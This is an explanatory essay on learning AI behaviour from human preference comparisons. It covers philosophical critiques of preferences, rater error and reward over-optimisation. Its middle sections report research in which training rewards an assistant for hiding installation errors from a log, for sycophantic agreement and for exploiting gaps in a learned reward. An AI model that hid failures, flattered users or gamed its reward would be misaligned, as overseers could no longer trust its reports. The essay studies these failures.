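Where tastes differ, a system can give different people different answers. Suppose half of users value only response A and half value only response B. Any single policy provides half of the possible benefit on average, while a system that adapts to each user's group can give everyone the response they value. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that learns from one comparison per user and achieves Gölz and colleagues' best possible bound for every group at once, even when groups overlap.

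They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated the comparisons. For the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Both numbers are far below the worst cases in the theory, though choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among the possible answers to a question. If a user's group does not help predict their preferences, the method's worst-case bound is no better than before.

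Halpern and colleagues report that asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can be enough to work out how preferences vary across a population, provided those preferences have a fairly simple structure. They also warn that personal versions may reinforce people's existing views.

Personal versions are less useful when an answer affects people other than the user. Someone who wants a chatbot to refuse to explain how to make a weapon presumably wants it to refuse everyone. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study rules for such shared decisions. They assume that the developer already knows each person's preferences and can express them as weighted sums of features. One rule holds a separate vote on each decision. Another follows the preferences of a randomly chosen person, which would select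 B four times out of ten in the example of the strong minority. Neither rule lets anyone gain by lying about their preferences. A third maximises total benefit while limiting the harm to any person or group.

These rules answer the complaint that no good method of combining preferences exists, but they give different results, so someone has to choose between them. Halpern and colleagues describe a response worth 2 units to everyone and another worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, so a developer who cares only about the total has no reason to prefer either, while one who cares about equality should choose the first. If each person compares the two responses once, without mistakes, each response wins half the time, and the developer can't tell from the comparisons whether people are split or indifferent.

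## The view that preferences are evidence of a standard and not the standard itself

Voting rules take people's preferences as given and differ only in how they combine them. Some philosophers and computer scientists object to taking preferences as given. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people build their preferences out of values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence of what people value, but satisfying them should not be the goal of training. They call the opposing view preferentist. In its simplest form, it holds that an AI system should satisfy the preferences of the person it serves, or the combined preferences of everyone it serves if there are many.

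### What a preference leaves out

Suppose two raters compare answers to a question about a rash, and both choose a short answer with no diagnosis over a long one with a confident diagnosis. One thinks it would be dishonest to name a disease from a written description, and the other just likes short answers. Their comparisons are identical, but they would disagree if they had to choose between a long, cautious answer and a short, overconfident one.

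Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe preference as a thin concept, because it means only that one option ranks above another. Philosophers contrast thin concepts with thick ones, such as honesty, humour and health, which both describe and evaluate a thing. To predict what people would choose in a new case and still endorse afterwards, a system needs to model the thick concepts behind their choices.

The paper sketches a three-stage model in which a person evaluates each option under several concepts, such as honesty and kindness, weighs the results against each other where she can, and then decides. A comparison records only the decision. People don't always go through every stage, since habit can replace the earlier ones.

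A preferentist could reply that a reward model can treat honesty and kindness as features and learn a weight for each. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this helps but is too simple. Nobody can tell from the text alone whether a research paper is novel, which depends on what others have published, or whether an answer is helpful, which depends on what the person asking was trying to do. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that language models may have learned from human writing roughly what such words mean, so the objection is weaker against a reward model built from a language model than against one that uses a few hand-picked features.

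Researchers often skip the question of what values are. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found these by following citations of four influential papers, including the backflip and InstructGPT papers. Most of the 94 didn't define values and used preferences as a stand-in. The search covered papers only up to 2024, and the reviewers, who are critics of the practice, classified the papers themselves.

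### Good of its kind

A rater asked which of two answers is better might report which one she would rather receive. Or she might judge which is better for an assistant to give, much as a teacher who dislikes sonnets can still pick the better of two. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the second a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgement and think raters usually make this kind. They point out that raters judge how well a robot achieves its goal or a response follows instructions, not what they want for themselves. On this reading, raters apply a standard, such as harmlessness, and the reward model learns an approximation of it from their choices, so researchers misdescribe their method when they say it aligns a system with people's preferences.

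Peter Geach's *Good and Evil* (1956) is a classic source for the idea that "good" depends on the kind of thing being judged. Geach compared the phrases "red car" and "good car". If you can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, you can work out together that it is a red car. You can't work out in this way that it is a good car, because a thing can only be good as a particular kind of thing.

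Geach thought that "good" takes its meaning from the noun it describes. Once we know what a hygrometer is for, we know what a good one is, whatever our tastes. Someone who cares nothing for cricket but understands the game can describe a good pitch for batting. He also gave a reason to treat choices as evidence of what is good. A person who wants a knife will normally choose one he thinks is a good knife, though there can be exceptions and he may be wrong about knives.

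The backflip experiment fits this account well, because the word "backflip" names the kind of thing being judged and the researchers could judge most clips without relying on their own tastes. On the other tasks, contractors had to pick the clip in which "better things happen". Geach argued that "thing" and "event" are too empty to supply a standard, which explains why the contractors also needed a guide to each task. Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism but a good fate for a man who wanted to be worshipped, and it makes no sense to ask whether it was simply a good event.

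Knowing what the word means helps less in judging an assistant than in judging a hygrometer. People want an assistant to do as they ask, tell them the truth and refuse to help with some crimes, but the word doesn't settle what the assistant should do when these conflict. Geach admitted that "good man" was much harder to explain than "good knife", although he thought philosophers could overcome the difficulty.

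Pigden, in *Identifying Goodness*, argues against Geach that "good" also has uses that are not tied to a kind. We can call a nuclear missile bad even if it is an excellent missile. Similarly, a model might write a very good phishing email. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that the relevant kind is an assistant's response, and that a good assistant would refuse. But this reply builds a moral standard into the word "assistant", so they would still need to explain where that standard comes from.

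Developers have not always supplied a standard. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) examine the common aim of making language models helpful, honest and harmless in *Helpful, harmless, honest?* They quote Anthropic researchers who wrote in 2022 that they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. If raters have different ideas of harmlessness, their comparisons are evidence of several standards, and nobody has chosen among them.

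Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also criticise a method in which Anthropic used an AI system to compare responses. Anthropic told the system to pick the less harmful response, and equated this with the one a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would more likely say. The less harmful of two responses can still be harmful, and the wise response may not be the polite one. Many harms also depend on where and how people use a system, which a judge can't see from two responses alone.

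### Whether "good" can be defined from "better"

Comparisons might still yield a standard if being good is only a matter of being better than something else. Broome (1993), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, argues that it is. He contrasts goodness with width. "The Mississippi is wide" means that it is wider than a typical river, which is purely a comparison. But "an electron has no width" means more than that nothing is narrower, because width has an absolute zero. Broome thinks that goodness has no such zero in any sense that matters for ethics, so if you knew which was better in every possible pair of alternatives, you would know everything about goodness.

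Broome says that when we call something good, we are usually comparing it with an obvious alternative. "It is a good thing you remembered the corkscrew" means that forgetting it would have been worse. Different questions can require different alternatives. In his later book *Weighing Lives*, a person's well-being is at zero when living on at that level would be neither better nor worse for her than dying. He sets a separate neutral level for a new person, at which adding her to the population would be neither better nor worse. Similarly, a response could be better than silence for the user but worse for everyone else.

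Broome's argument supports using comparisons in principle, but it also shows why a ranking of responses is not enough. Someone who knew only which lives are better than which would not know which are worth living. To find out, she would need a comparison from outside the ranking, between a world that contains a given life and one that doesn't. A ranking of a model's responses needs an outside comparison too, such as the option to reject every response, which Rho and Lee gave their raters.

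Listing ingredients is not a reliable way to fix the zero. Broome considers calling a life neutral if it contains none of the things that make lives better or worse, such as pleasure and pain. He objects that we could still ask whether it would have been better if a person with such a life had never lived. If so, we would surely call the life bad. A developer who defines an acceptable response as one with no toxic or false content faces a similar problem. "I can't help with that" would meet this definition, even as a reply to a parent whose child has just swallowed bleach.

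Broome's conclusion does not apply directly to a standard learned from raters. His argument is about what is actually better, and he says he is not claiming any link between betterness and people's preferences. A complete record of a rater's choices therefore shows what is better only if she is always right.

Someone also has to choose the alternative for each comparison. The choice is obvious for the corkscrew, but a developer could compare a response about chest pain with silence, a leaflet or a doctor's advice. Naming the kind of response helps narrow the choice, since "good for a doctor" and "good for a search engine" suggest different comparisons. But the standard then depends on that name as well as on the rater's ranking.

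### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

In some pairs, perhaps neither option is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a person who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better, but that doesn't make them equal. As Boot explains, if two options were exactly equal, a small improvement to one would make it better, but an extra £10 a month in the second country would probably not settle her choice.

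Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that a fourth relation can hold in such cases, which she calls "on a par". Others think that the options cannot be compared at all, or that "better" is vague. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that one of Chang's main arguments is probably a version of the old puzzle about how many grains make a heap, and Boot rejects one of the argument's premises. Even if Chang is right, Broome's reduction may still hold, because Carlson, in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, defines parity using only the relation "better than".

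Such cases are harder to handle with a reward model than with Broome's account. Suppose a rater compares a gentle reply to a bereaved person with a practical one. She can't say that either is better, so she picks each half the time. She picks an improved version of the practical reply over the original 88% of the time, but over the gentle reply still only half the time. No scores fit these choices, because the gentle reply would need the same score as two replies whose scores differ by 2.

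If the dataset compares each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put the gentle reply halfway between the two practical ones, about 0.54 from each. The reward model then predicts that she prefers the improved practical reply to the gentle one 63% of the time. Training on these scores favours the improved practical reply, although she never judged it better than the gentle one.

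Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest keeping a separate score for each value, or giving each option a range of scores. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang proves mathematically that ranges cannot represent options that are on a par. If she is right about these cases, ranges may be the wrong remedy, though they could still suit options that cannot be compared.

Some decision theorists regard gaps in a person's preferences as irrational because a trader could exploit them. The rater might swap the improved practical reply for the gentle one, and then the gentle one for the original practical reply, ending up with something worse than she started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite recent work showing that she can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. They think a good assistant would treat such a choice as hard and help the person make it,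 without pretending to know the answer. Comparisons could at least record that a rater found two options incomparable, but Christiano and colleagues discarded the pairs their raters marked this way.

### What the critics would put in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Iason Gabriel's 2020 proposal that an AI system should do what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it. They agree that the goal should be moral but find the principle too abstract to apply. They propose training each system to meet the standards of its role. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should respect its user's values without harming other people.

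They want the people a system affects to negotiate these standards, because people who disagree about which outcomes are best may still agree on rules. In one of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories. Adding up these answers might measure how much users would enjoy the model, but it would not establish whether the model should write the stories. A negotiated rule could give copyright holders a veto.

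*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues including Gabriel, proposes replacing preference orderings with "thick models of value", which would represent what people care about and how their values are connected. Someone who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or under social pressure, so a preference ordering can't distinguish the two. It also can't record that she values honesty because honesty makes trust possible. When two communities disagree about free speech, their rankings show only that they disagree, whereas their reasons might give them something to discuss. Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

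In the workshop paper *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) reject preferences for a different reason. They think the deeper problem is that people's values can be bad, even when a system represents them perfectly. If the people negotiating a standard all tolerate bribery, they may agree to permit it. Kazeev and Phan therefore propose a floor of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that no vote could lower. Above that floor, a system could adapt to local customs and legitimate differences in values.

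Within the floor, competence is the goal and the other three are constraints, so a system may not trade honesty for better results. Kazeev and Phan note that exaggerating a treatment's benefits can make patients more likely to keep taking it. A system judged only by health outcomes would learn to exaggerate, but their constraint forbids this even when it helps. They also propose tests that don't depend on a rater's approval, such as scoring a model's forecasts or checking whether the confidence it expresses matches its internal probabilities.

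### Whether every standard is a preference

Preferentists can say that the standard is what a rater would prefer if she knew the relevant facts and had thought carefully. This allows for careless choices, and it may also explain the copyright veto, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves suggest that everyone might prefer the veto once they understood its costs and benefits. On this view, too, a rater's actual choices are only evidence, and the dispute is about whether they are evidence of her informed preferences or of something else.

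Edelman and colleagues reply that preferences don't determine how to correct preferences. Economists sometimes exclude choices that people make under the influence of addiction, for example, but they need some idea of a healthy life to decide which choices those are. A developer also needs such ideas to choose which comparisons to ask about, because the number of possible comparisons is infinite. To find out whether someone values integrity, a developer has to know that integrity can require telling an unkind truth or keeping a promise under pressure, and ask about those cases.

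Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people's values can change even when they haven't become better informed. Someone who takes up a new way of life may come to want different things, and someone who lives under oppression may stop wanting what she can't have. More information wouldn't necessarily show whether a system should serve a person's earlier or later preferences.

It is also unclear whether people have settled preferences to correct. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites experiments in which people viewed a medical treatment more favourably when researchers described it by its survival rate than by its death rate, though the probabilities were the same. This is a weak objection to informed preferences, since someone who saw both descriptions could work out that they are equivalent. The paper also counts values as one layer of a person's preferences, alongside short-term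 wants, practical goals and identity. If preferences include values, part of the dispute is only about what the word "preference" covers.

The preferentist can also ask where the critics' own standards come from. If people negotiate what makes a good assistant, they will presumably ask for what they want, so the standard they agree on may just be their preferences.

Geach's account of kinds avoids this objection best, at least where the kind is clear. If every rater came to prefer forward rolls, a forward roll still wouldn't be a backflip. The researchers' preferences determined only which trick they would teach Hopper. But "assistant" has no such settled meaning, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say society will have to decide what a good assistant is.

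The negotiated standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose are harder to separate from preferences. When people can't negotiate, the standards are those they would agree on if they could, which sounds much like asking for their informed preferences. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the standards to rest on grounds nobody could reasonably reject, not just on what each side wants or can extract from the other. Whether a rejection is reasonable doesn't depend only on what anyone wants, but people still have to judge it.

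Kazeev and Phan only partly escape the objection. Their accuracy tests avoid it, because a forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain on a hundred days should see rain on about ninety of them, whatever anyone prefers. But they defend the floor as a whole by saying it reflects what people aspire to when they think about the AI they would actually want, which is very close to an informed preference. Their measure of competence also depends on the user's goal. They separately argue for lawfulness on the grounds that large-scale cooperation depends on predictable rules, but this assumes that such cooperation is worth having.

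However, the preferentist's objection proves less than it seems to. An accountant prefers correct sums, but her preference doesn't make them correct. Similarly, people who support a standard of honesty usually prefer honest systems, but it doesn't follow that their preference makes honesty good. But the critics haven't shown that what makes an assistant good is independent of what people would want on reflection.

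A developer can decide how to treat raters' choices without settling that question. Both the critics and the defenders of informed preferences accept that a unanimous panel of raters can be wrong, which would be impossible if the raters' choices were the standard. Both sides therefore need to know what kinds of mistakes raters make and how often.

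## Whether raters can tell better from worse

Relying on people to recognise good behaviour works only if raters choose the better of two behaviours. But raters thought a simulated robot hand was grasping objects when it was only placing itself between the camera and the object, until OpenAI added lines that showed depth.

These raters knew what a grasp was and wanted to see one, but they were wrong about where the hand was. A rater can only judge what she believes happened, and her choice doesn't show whether that belief is true.

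### Raters who see only part of what happens

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study this problem mathematically. In their main example, an AI assistant installs software and the rater reads only the log. The assistant can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. Suppose the possible results have these values:

| What happened | True value | What the log contains | Value the rater expects |
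|---|---|---|---|
| Installation worked | 6 | A success message | 6 |
| Installation failed, error visible | −5 | An error message | −5 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | −6 | Nothing | −0.6 |
| Assistant skipped the installation | 0 | Nothing | −0.6 |

The rater can't tell the last two cases apart. Here she thinks an empty log has a 10% chance of hiding a failure, so she values it at 10% of −6, or −0.6.

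Under the Bradley-Terry model, she prefers the hidden failure to the visible one 99% of the time, but would do so only 27% of the time if she knew what had happened. If the installation works on half of all attempts, an assistant that leaves errors visible earns 0.5 on average, while one that hides them earns 0 but seems to earn 2.7. Training on her choices therefore favours hiding errors, unless she thinks that more than five in six empty logs conceal a failure. In simulations of their own version of this example, Lang and colleagues found that the policy switched at exactly the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

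Suspicious raters cause a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation leaves the log empty by default, and the rater assumes that an empty log means the assistant did nothing. The assistant learns to print a long record, even though the rater would rather not read it. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving they have worked, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

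They prove that if the same events always look the same to the rater, and training finds a policy that looks best to her but isn't, that policy must go wrong in at least one of these two ways. Compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best to her, it makes her overestimate its results by more, which they call deceptive inflation, or it gives up real value to stop her underestimating them, which they call overjustification. Neither requires the system to intend to deceive her.

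More comparisons would not expose the hidden errors, which somebody can only discover by trying to run the software. More comparisons do average out random mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button. But a rater who reads the same log a thousand times forms the same belief each time, and so will most other raters. With unlimited data, the reward model learns exactly how good each log looks to them. It will predict new choices as well as any model could, and the win rates will pass the Bradley-Terry model's consistency checks, because the scores for how good the logs look are consistent with each other.

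### Modelling what the rater believes

If the learner were given the rater's beliefs, it could treat her choice as a judgment of what she thought had happened. When she approves of a hand that she thinks is holding a ball, the learner should reward holding the ball. Lang and colleagues tested this in four toy cases, using a simulated rater and giving the learner her exact beliefs. Training that accounted for those beliefs produced the best policy in three cases, compared with none for standard training, though the researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck.

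The remaining case failed because the rater's choices don't contain enough information. A successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so her choices show only the average value of the two outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. A reward function that greatly favours success with errors suppressed can fit her choices as well as the true one does, and a policy trained on it may hide errors.

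People also don't assign a probability to every possible sequence of events inside a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest describing a person's belief by the features they think are present, such as simplicity or a security hole. Suppose an evaluator values working code at 1 and subtracts 4 for a security hole. Two programs both work and both contain a hole, but she spots only the hole in the first, so she values the programs at −3 and 1. A learner that assumes she saw both holes can't explain the difference, but one that accounts for the hole she missed can use the difference to infer how much she penalizes a hole.

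If a rater never spots a security hole in any program, her judgements don't show how much she cares about them. A reward function that favours security holes would then fit all her judgements.

Lang and Forré propose using a large pretrained model to represent what evaluators believe, but they report no experiment. A developer who knew every hole that evaluators had missed could point each one out. The proposal is therefore most useful if predicting what people tend to miss is easier than checking each program.

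### Attention and habit

Raters also make mistakes about things they could see if they looked harder. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models a rater whose time and concentration are limited. If p is the chance that she chooses A over B, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = habit + attention × (value of A − value of B)

The values are the ones the rater would give the responses after careful thought. Attention measures how much the difference in value affects her choice. Habit covers anything that pushes her towards one response regardless of its value, such as a preference for familiar formats. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which habit is 0 and attention is always 1.

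Suppose she chooses A 73% of the time, which makes the left-hand side 1. Many explanations fit:

| Explanation | Value of A − value of B | Attention | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better, and she can see it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A is far better, but the difference is hard to see | 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A is worse, but she likes its format | −1 | 1 | 2 |

Xing proves that this ambiguity affects any number of options. Without some restriction on habit, every set of values fits every set of win rates. Neither a larger reward model nor more comparisons of the same kind can resolve this. An even split is just as ambiguous, because it could mean that two answers are equally good or that nobody noticed a serious flaw in one of them.

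If the developer can rule out habits and raters pay some attention, majority choices show which of two options is better. Standard training can still get the order wrong. Suppose A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, and raters find the difference between B and C much easier to see than the others. They prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. Every majority is right, but a reward model trained equally on all three pairs ranks B first. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that such a model ranks options by their average win rates, and B's average is 64% while A's is 60%.

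Low attention also makes each comparison less informative. The information is proportional to the square of attention, so when raters are a tenth as attentive, a developer needs about a hundred times as many comparisons to find out which option is better.

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. After excluding ties and rarely compared pairs, he had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. About 4.2% of the variation in the win rates (measured on the log scale above) was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average, and the probability of it producing 4.2% or more is below 1%.

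The effect was small, and it became only borderline significant when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. He also accepts that cycles can arise from pooling many people's votes on many prompts, as they did with Ann, Ben and Cat. The votes are therefore evidence against a single score for each model, but they are not evidence that attention is the cause.

His second case study uses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew which bar was closer and by how much. The most sensitive participant responded to a given difference in closeness six times as strongly as the least sensitive. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response time therefore gave some information about the size of the difference,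 while a single choice gave almost none.

Participants were also more likely to choose the bar they had looked at for longer. An extra second of looking was associated with about as large a change in their choices as a full step in quality, though people may look longer at a bar because they are already inclined to choose it.

Xing recommends that developers record response times, which would help separate close calls from easy ones. But response times may not reveal hidden flaws. The participants could see both bars and knew what to look for, whereas a rater fooled by a robot hand has no reason to hesitate.

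### Separating values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) had earlier reached a similar conclusion about human behaviour in general. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, they divide an explanation of someone's behaviour into what she wants and how she turns wants into actions. They prove that any set of wants can explain any behaviour if the way she turns wants into actions is free to vary.

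A rater who always chooses the longer answer may want long answers and be good at choosing them, want short answers and get it wrong every time, or have no preference and choose the longer one by reflex. Most people would suggest a fourth explanation, that she wants accurate answers and mistakes length for accuracy.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit, doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. By this measure the first three explanations are among the simplest available, because they need little more than a description of what the rater does. The fourth is more complex because it also includes her bias. Reversing both her wants and her way of choosing gives an explanation about as simple as the original. Part of this argument is informal,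 because the length of a program depends on the programming language.

Nobody seriously thinks that raters always choose the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so they must share assumptions that rule out such absurd explanations. But the learner can't infer these assumptions from behaviour alone. One of them is that raters usually choose the better answer, and to test it researchers have to compare raters' choices with another kind of evidence.

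### What sways raters

A common worry is that raters reward sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness half of Anthropic's dataset. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and measured how well each feature predicted the raters' choices when the others stayed the same. Agreeing with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors. But no feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

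Sharma and colleagues also ran a harder test. They collected 266 common misconceptions, had a model write thousands of replies agreeing with each one, and kept the reply that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, then compared this reply with one that corrected the user and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise.

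A reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, partly on human comparisons, did worse in some cases. It scored the sycophantic reply above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. This figure exaggerates the effect of agreement, because the bare correction gave no details and the sycophantic reply was written to be persuasive. Against a correction with an explanation, the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The reward model favoured truthful replies more often when Sharma and colleagues opened the conversation with a request for the truth, so it had learned something about truthfulness that its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect.

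Agreeing with a user is often correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, therefore checked whether the user was right. They used an AI grader to judge the user's claims and the responses in three datasets. In a separate test, the grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed with the user more than the rejected one, minus the percentage in which it agreed less:

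| Dataset | All claims | Correct factual claims | Wrong claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Most of this is reassuring. In all three datasets, the most common result was that both responses agreed with the user equally, and in two of them raters rewarded agreement more when the user was factually right than when the user was morally wrong. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where users vote on the responses they receive. People may judge less well when the answer is about their own conduct, although the three datasets also differ in their prompts and instructions. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers didn't hold the misconceptions they were judging, so that test may understate the problem for a product that learns from its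 own users.

A confident tone also misleads raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer.

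Another group of crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5. These ratings rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is perfect. Assertiveness may not have caused the higher ratings, since better answers may also sound more confident. In a separate experiment with 900 texts, refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. The crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in an answer when the researchers had secretly taken it from a different question. Their general impression of an answer seems to have affected their judgement of its facts.

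Hosking and colleagues collected scores rather than comparisons, and their experts were the researchers, who knew what they were testing. But their explanation, that raters can judge tone at a glance but have to work to check a fact, is plausible for comparisons too.

The evidence on length is more mixed. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study of programming questions by Samia Kabir and co-workers, in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and co-workers attributed this preference to the answers' wordy, chatty style. In Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries, however, when a change improved a summary by making it shorter, people recognised the improvement more often than the reward model did. Some of the bias towards length may therefore come from the network's training rather than from the raters.

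Formatting seems to follow a similar pattern. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers, and one answer in each pair used headings, bullet points and bold type. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time, which is too close to 50% to show a preference in so small a sample. Four of the five language models that judged the same pairs chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did.

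In these studies, raters usually prefer the truth when they can recognise it, and most of their biases are modest. But their mistakes are more common where facts are hard to check, and they tend to favour the same qualities, such as confidence and agreement. These mistakes matter more if training also makes models more convincing.

### Helping raters judge

Defenders of preference-based training never expected people to judge everything unaided, which is why Leike and colleagues proposed AI assistants for raters.

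In 2022, William Saunders and co-workers at OpenAI tested this idea by training language models to write critiques of summaries. Raters who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than raters who worked alone. The critiques helped them find both accidental flaws and flaws planted by people to mislead raters.

In 2024 Nat McAleese and co-workers, also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticise computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless. These results support both the critics' claim that unaided raters miss a great deal and the defenders' claim that help can correct this. The model sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, but reviewers who worked with it reported fewer of these than the model did alone, and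 caught about as many real bugs.

In Xing's terms, a good critique raises a rater's attention where it was low. He argues that choosing cleverer pairs to compare can't replace this, because a rater who can't see a flaw learns nothing when it appears in a different pair. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many low-effort judgements with a few high-effort ones in which the rater sees everything. They also suggest letting raters question the system about what it did, but they describe getting honest answers as an unsolved problem.

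A critique could help a rater find more flaws and still make their choice worse, for example by listing five trivial flaws in a correct answer and none in a wrong one. AI assistants also have biases, as the preference for formatting shows. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge reward values such as empathy and supportiveness, the small model they trained agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained to downplay those values.

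A more decisive experiment would use tasks where the researchers know which answer is better and the raters have to work it out. A model would write the worse answers to be as convincing as possible while containing serious flaws that raters usually miss. Some raters would judge alone, some with an honest AI critic, and some with a critic trained to defend the worse answer. The researchers would then repeat the test with more capable models writing the answers and the critiques.

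If raters with help kept choosing the better answer as the models improved, the argument from recognition would hold for tasks of that kind. If they chose the worse answer more than half the time, more comparisons would only make the reward model learn the wrong ranking more precisely. Researchers could run this test on security holes or drug doses, but not on tact, which only other people can judge.

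## What happens when the learned score is pushed hard or used in new situations

Training can go wrong even when every comparison is correct. Christiano and colleagues trained a Pong player on 5,500 comparisons, all collected at the beginning of training and made by a program that used the game's true score. The player learned to avoid losing points but not to score.

A Pong player loses a point by missing the ball and gains one when its opponent misses. An untrained player presses buttons at random and misses nearly every ball, so clips of its play probably contain many lost points and very few won. A reward model can predict most comparisons of such clips by learning only that missing is bad. Once the player can return the ball reliably, it reaches long rallies that no comparison covered. The reward model scores these rallies highly because the player never misses, but it hasn't learned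 that winning the point would be better.

Christiano and colleagues attribute such failures to the new situations a policy encounters as it improves. Optimisation makes any gap in the reward model matter because it searches for whatever scores highest. Suppose a reward model greatly overrates ten of a thousand unfamiliar behaviours and scores the rest accurately. Its average error is small, but training will tend to find those ten.

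### True quality against the learned score

Over-optimisation occurs when training raises a learned score so far that real quality falls. Measuring it requires knowing the real quality, but most language tasks have no formula for that, and asking people at every stage of many training runs would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project, called it the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the true quality.

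The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. Gao and colleagues used 90% of these labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the smaller models' scores and tracked the gold score. The learned score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

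They fitted a formula to the gold score for each of two ways of optimising:

Best-of-n sampling: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so it measures how far the policy has moved. The values of α and β are fitted to the data, and a larger β makes the curve turn down sooner. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score for best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and falls back to 0 when d is 5. Reward models have no natural zero, so Gao and colleagues set the starting model's average score to 0. The policy at d = 5 is therefore no better than the starting model, and pushing further makes it worse.

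Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses per prompt. The formula then correctly predicted the results of an experiment with up to 60,000.

Random error in the learned score can't explain the fall on its own, at least if the error follows a bell curve. Suppose the learned score is true quality plus noise, and the two vary equally. A response that scores 4 points above average will be about 2 points better than average. As we choose higher scorers, true quality rises half as fast as the score, but it keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to behaviour unlike anything in the comparisons. If longer answers were better throughout the data, a reward model may score length itself, and training will lengthen answers past the point where extra length helps. They had seen optimised models write very long answers in other experiments.

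Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model didn't over-optimise more than a smaller one, though the experiment included only two sizes.

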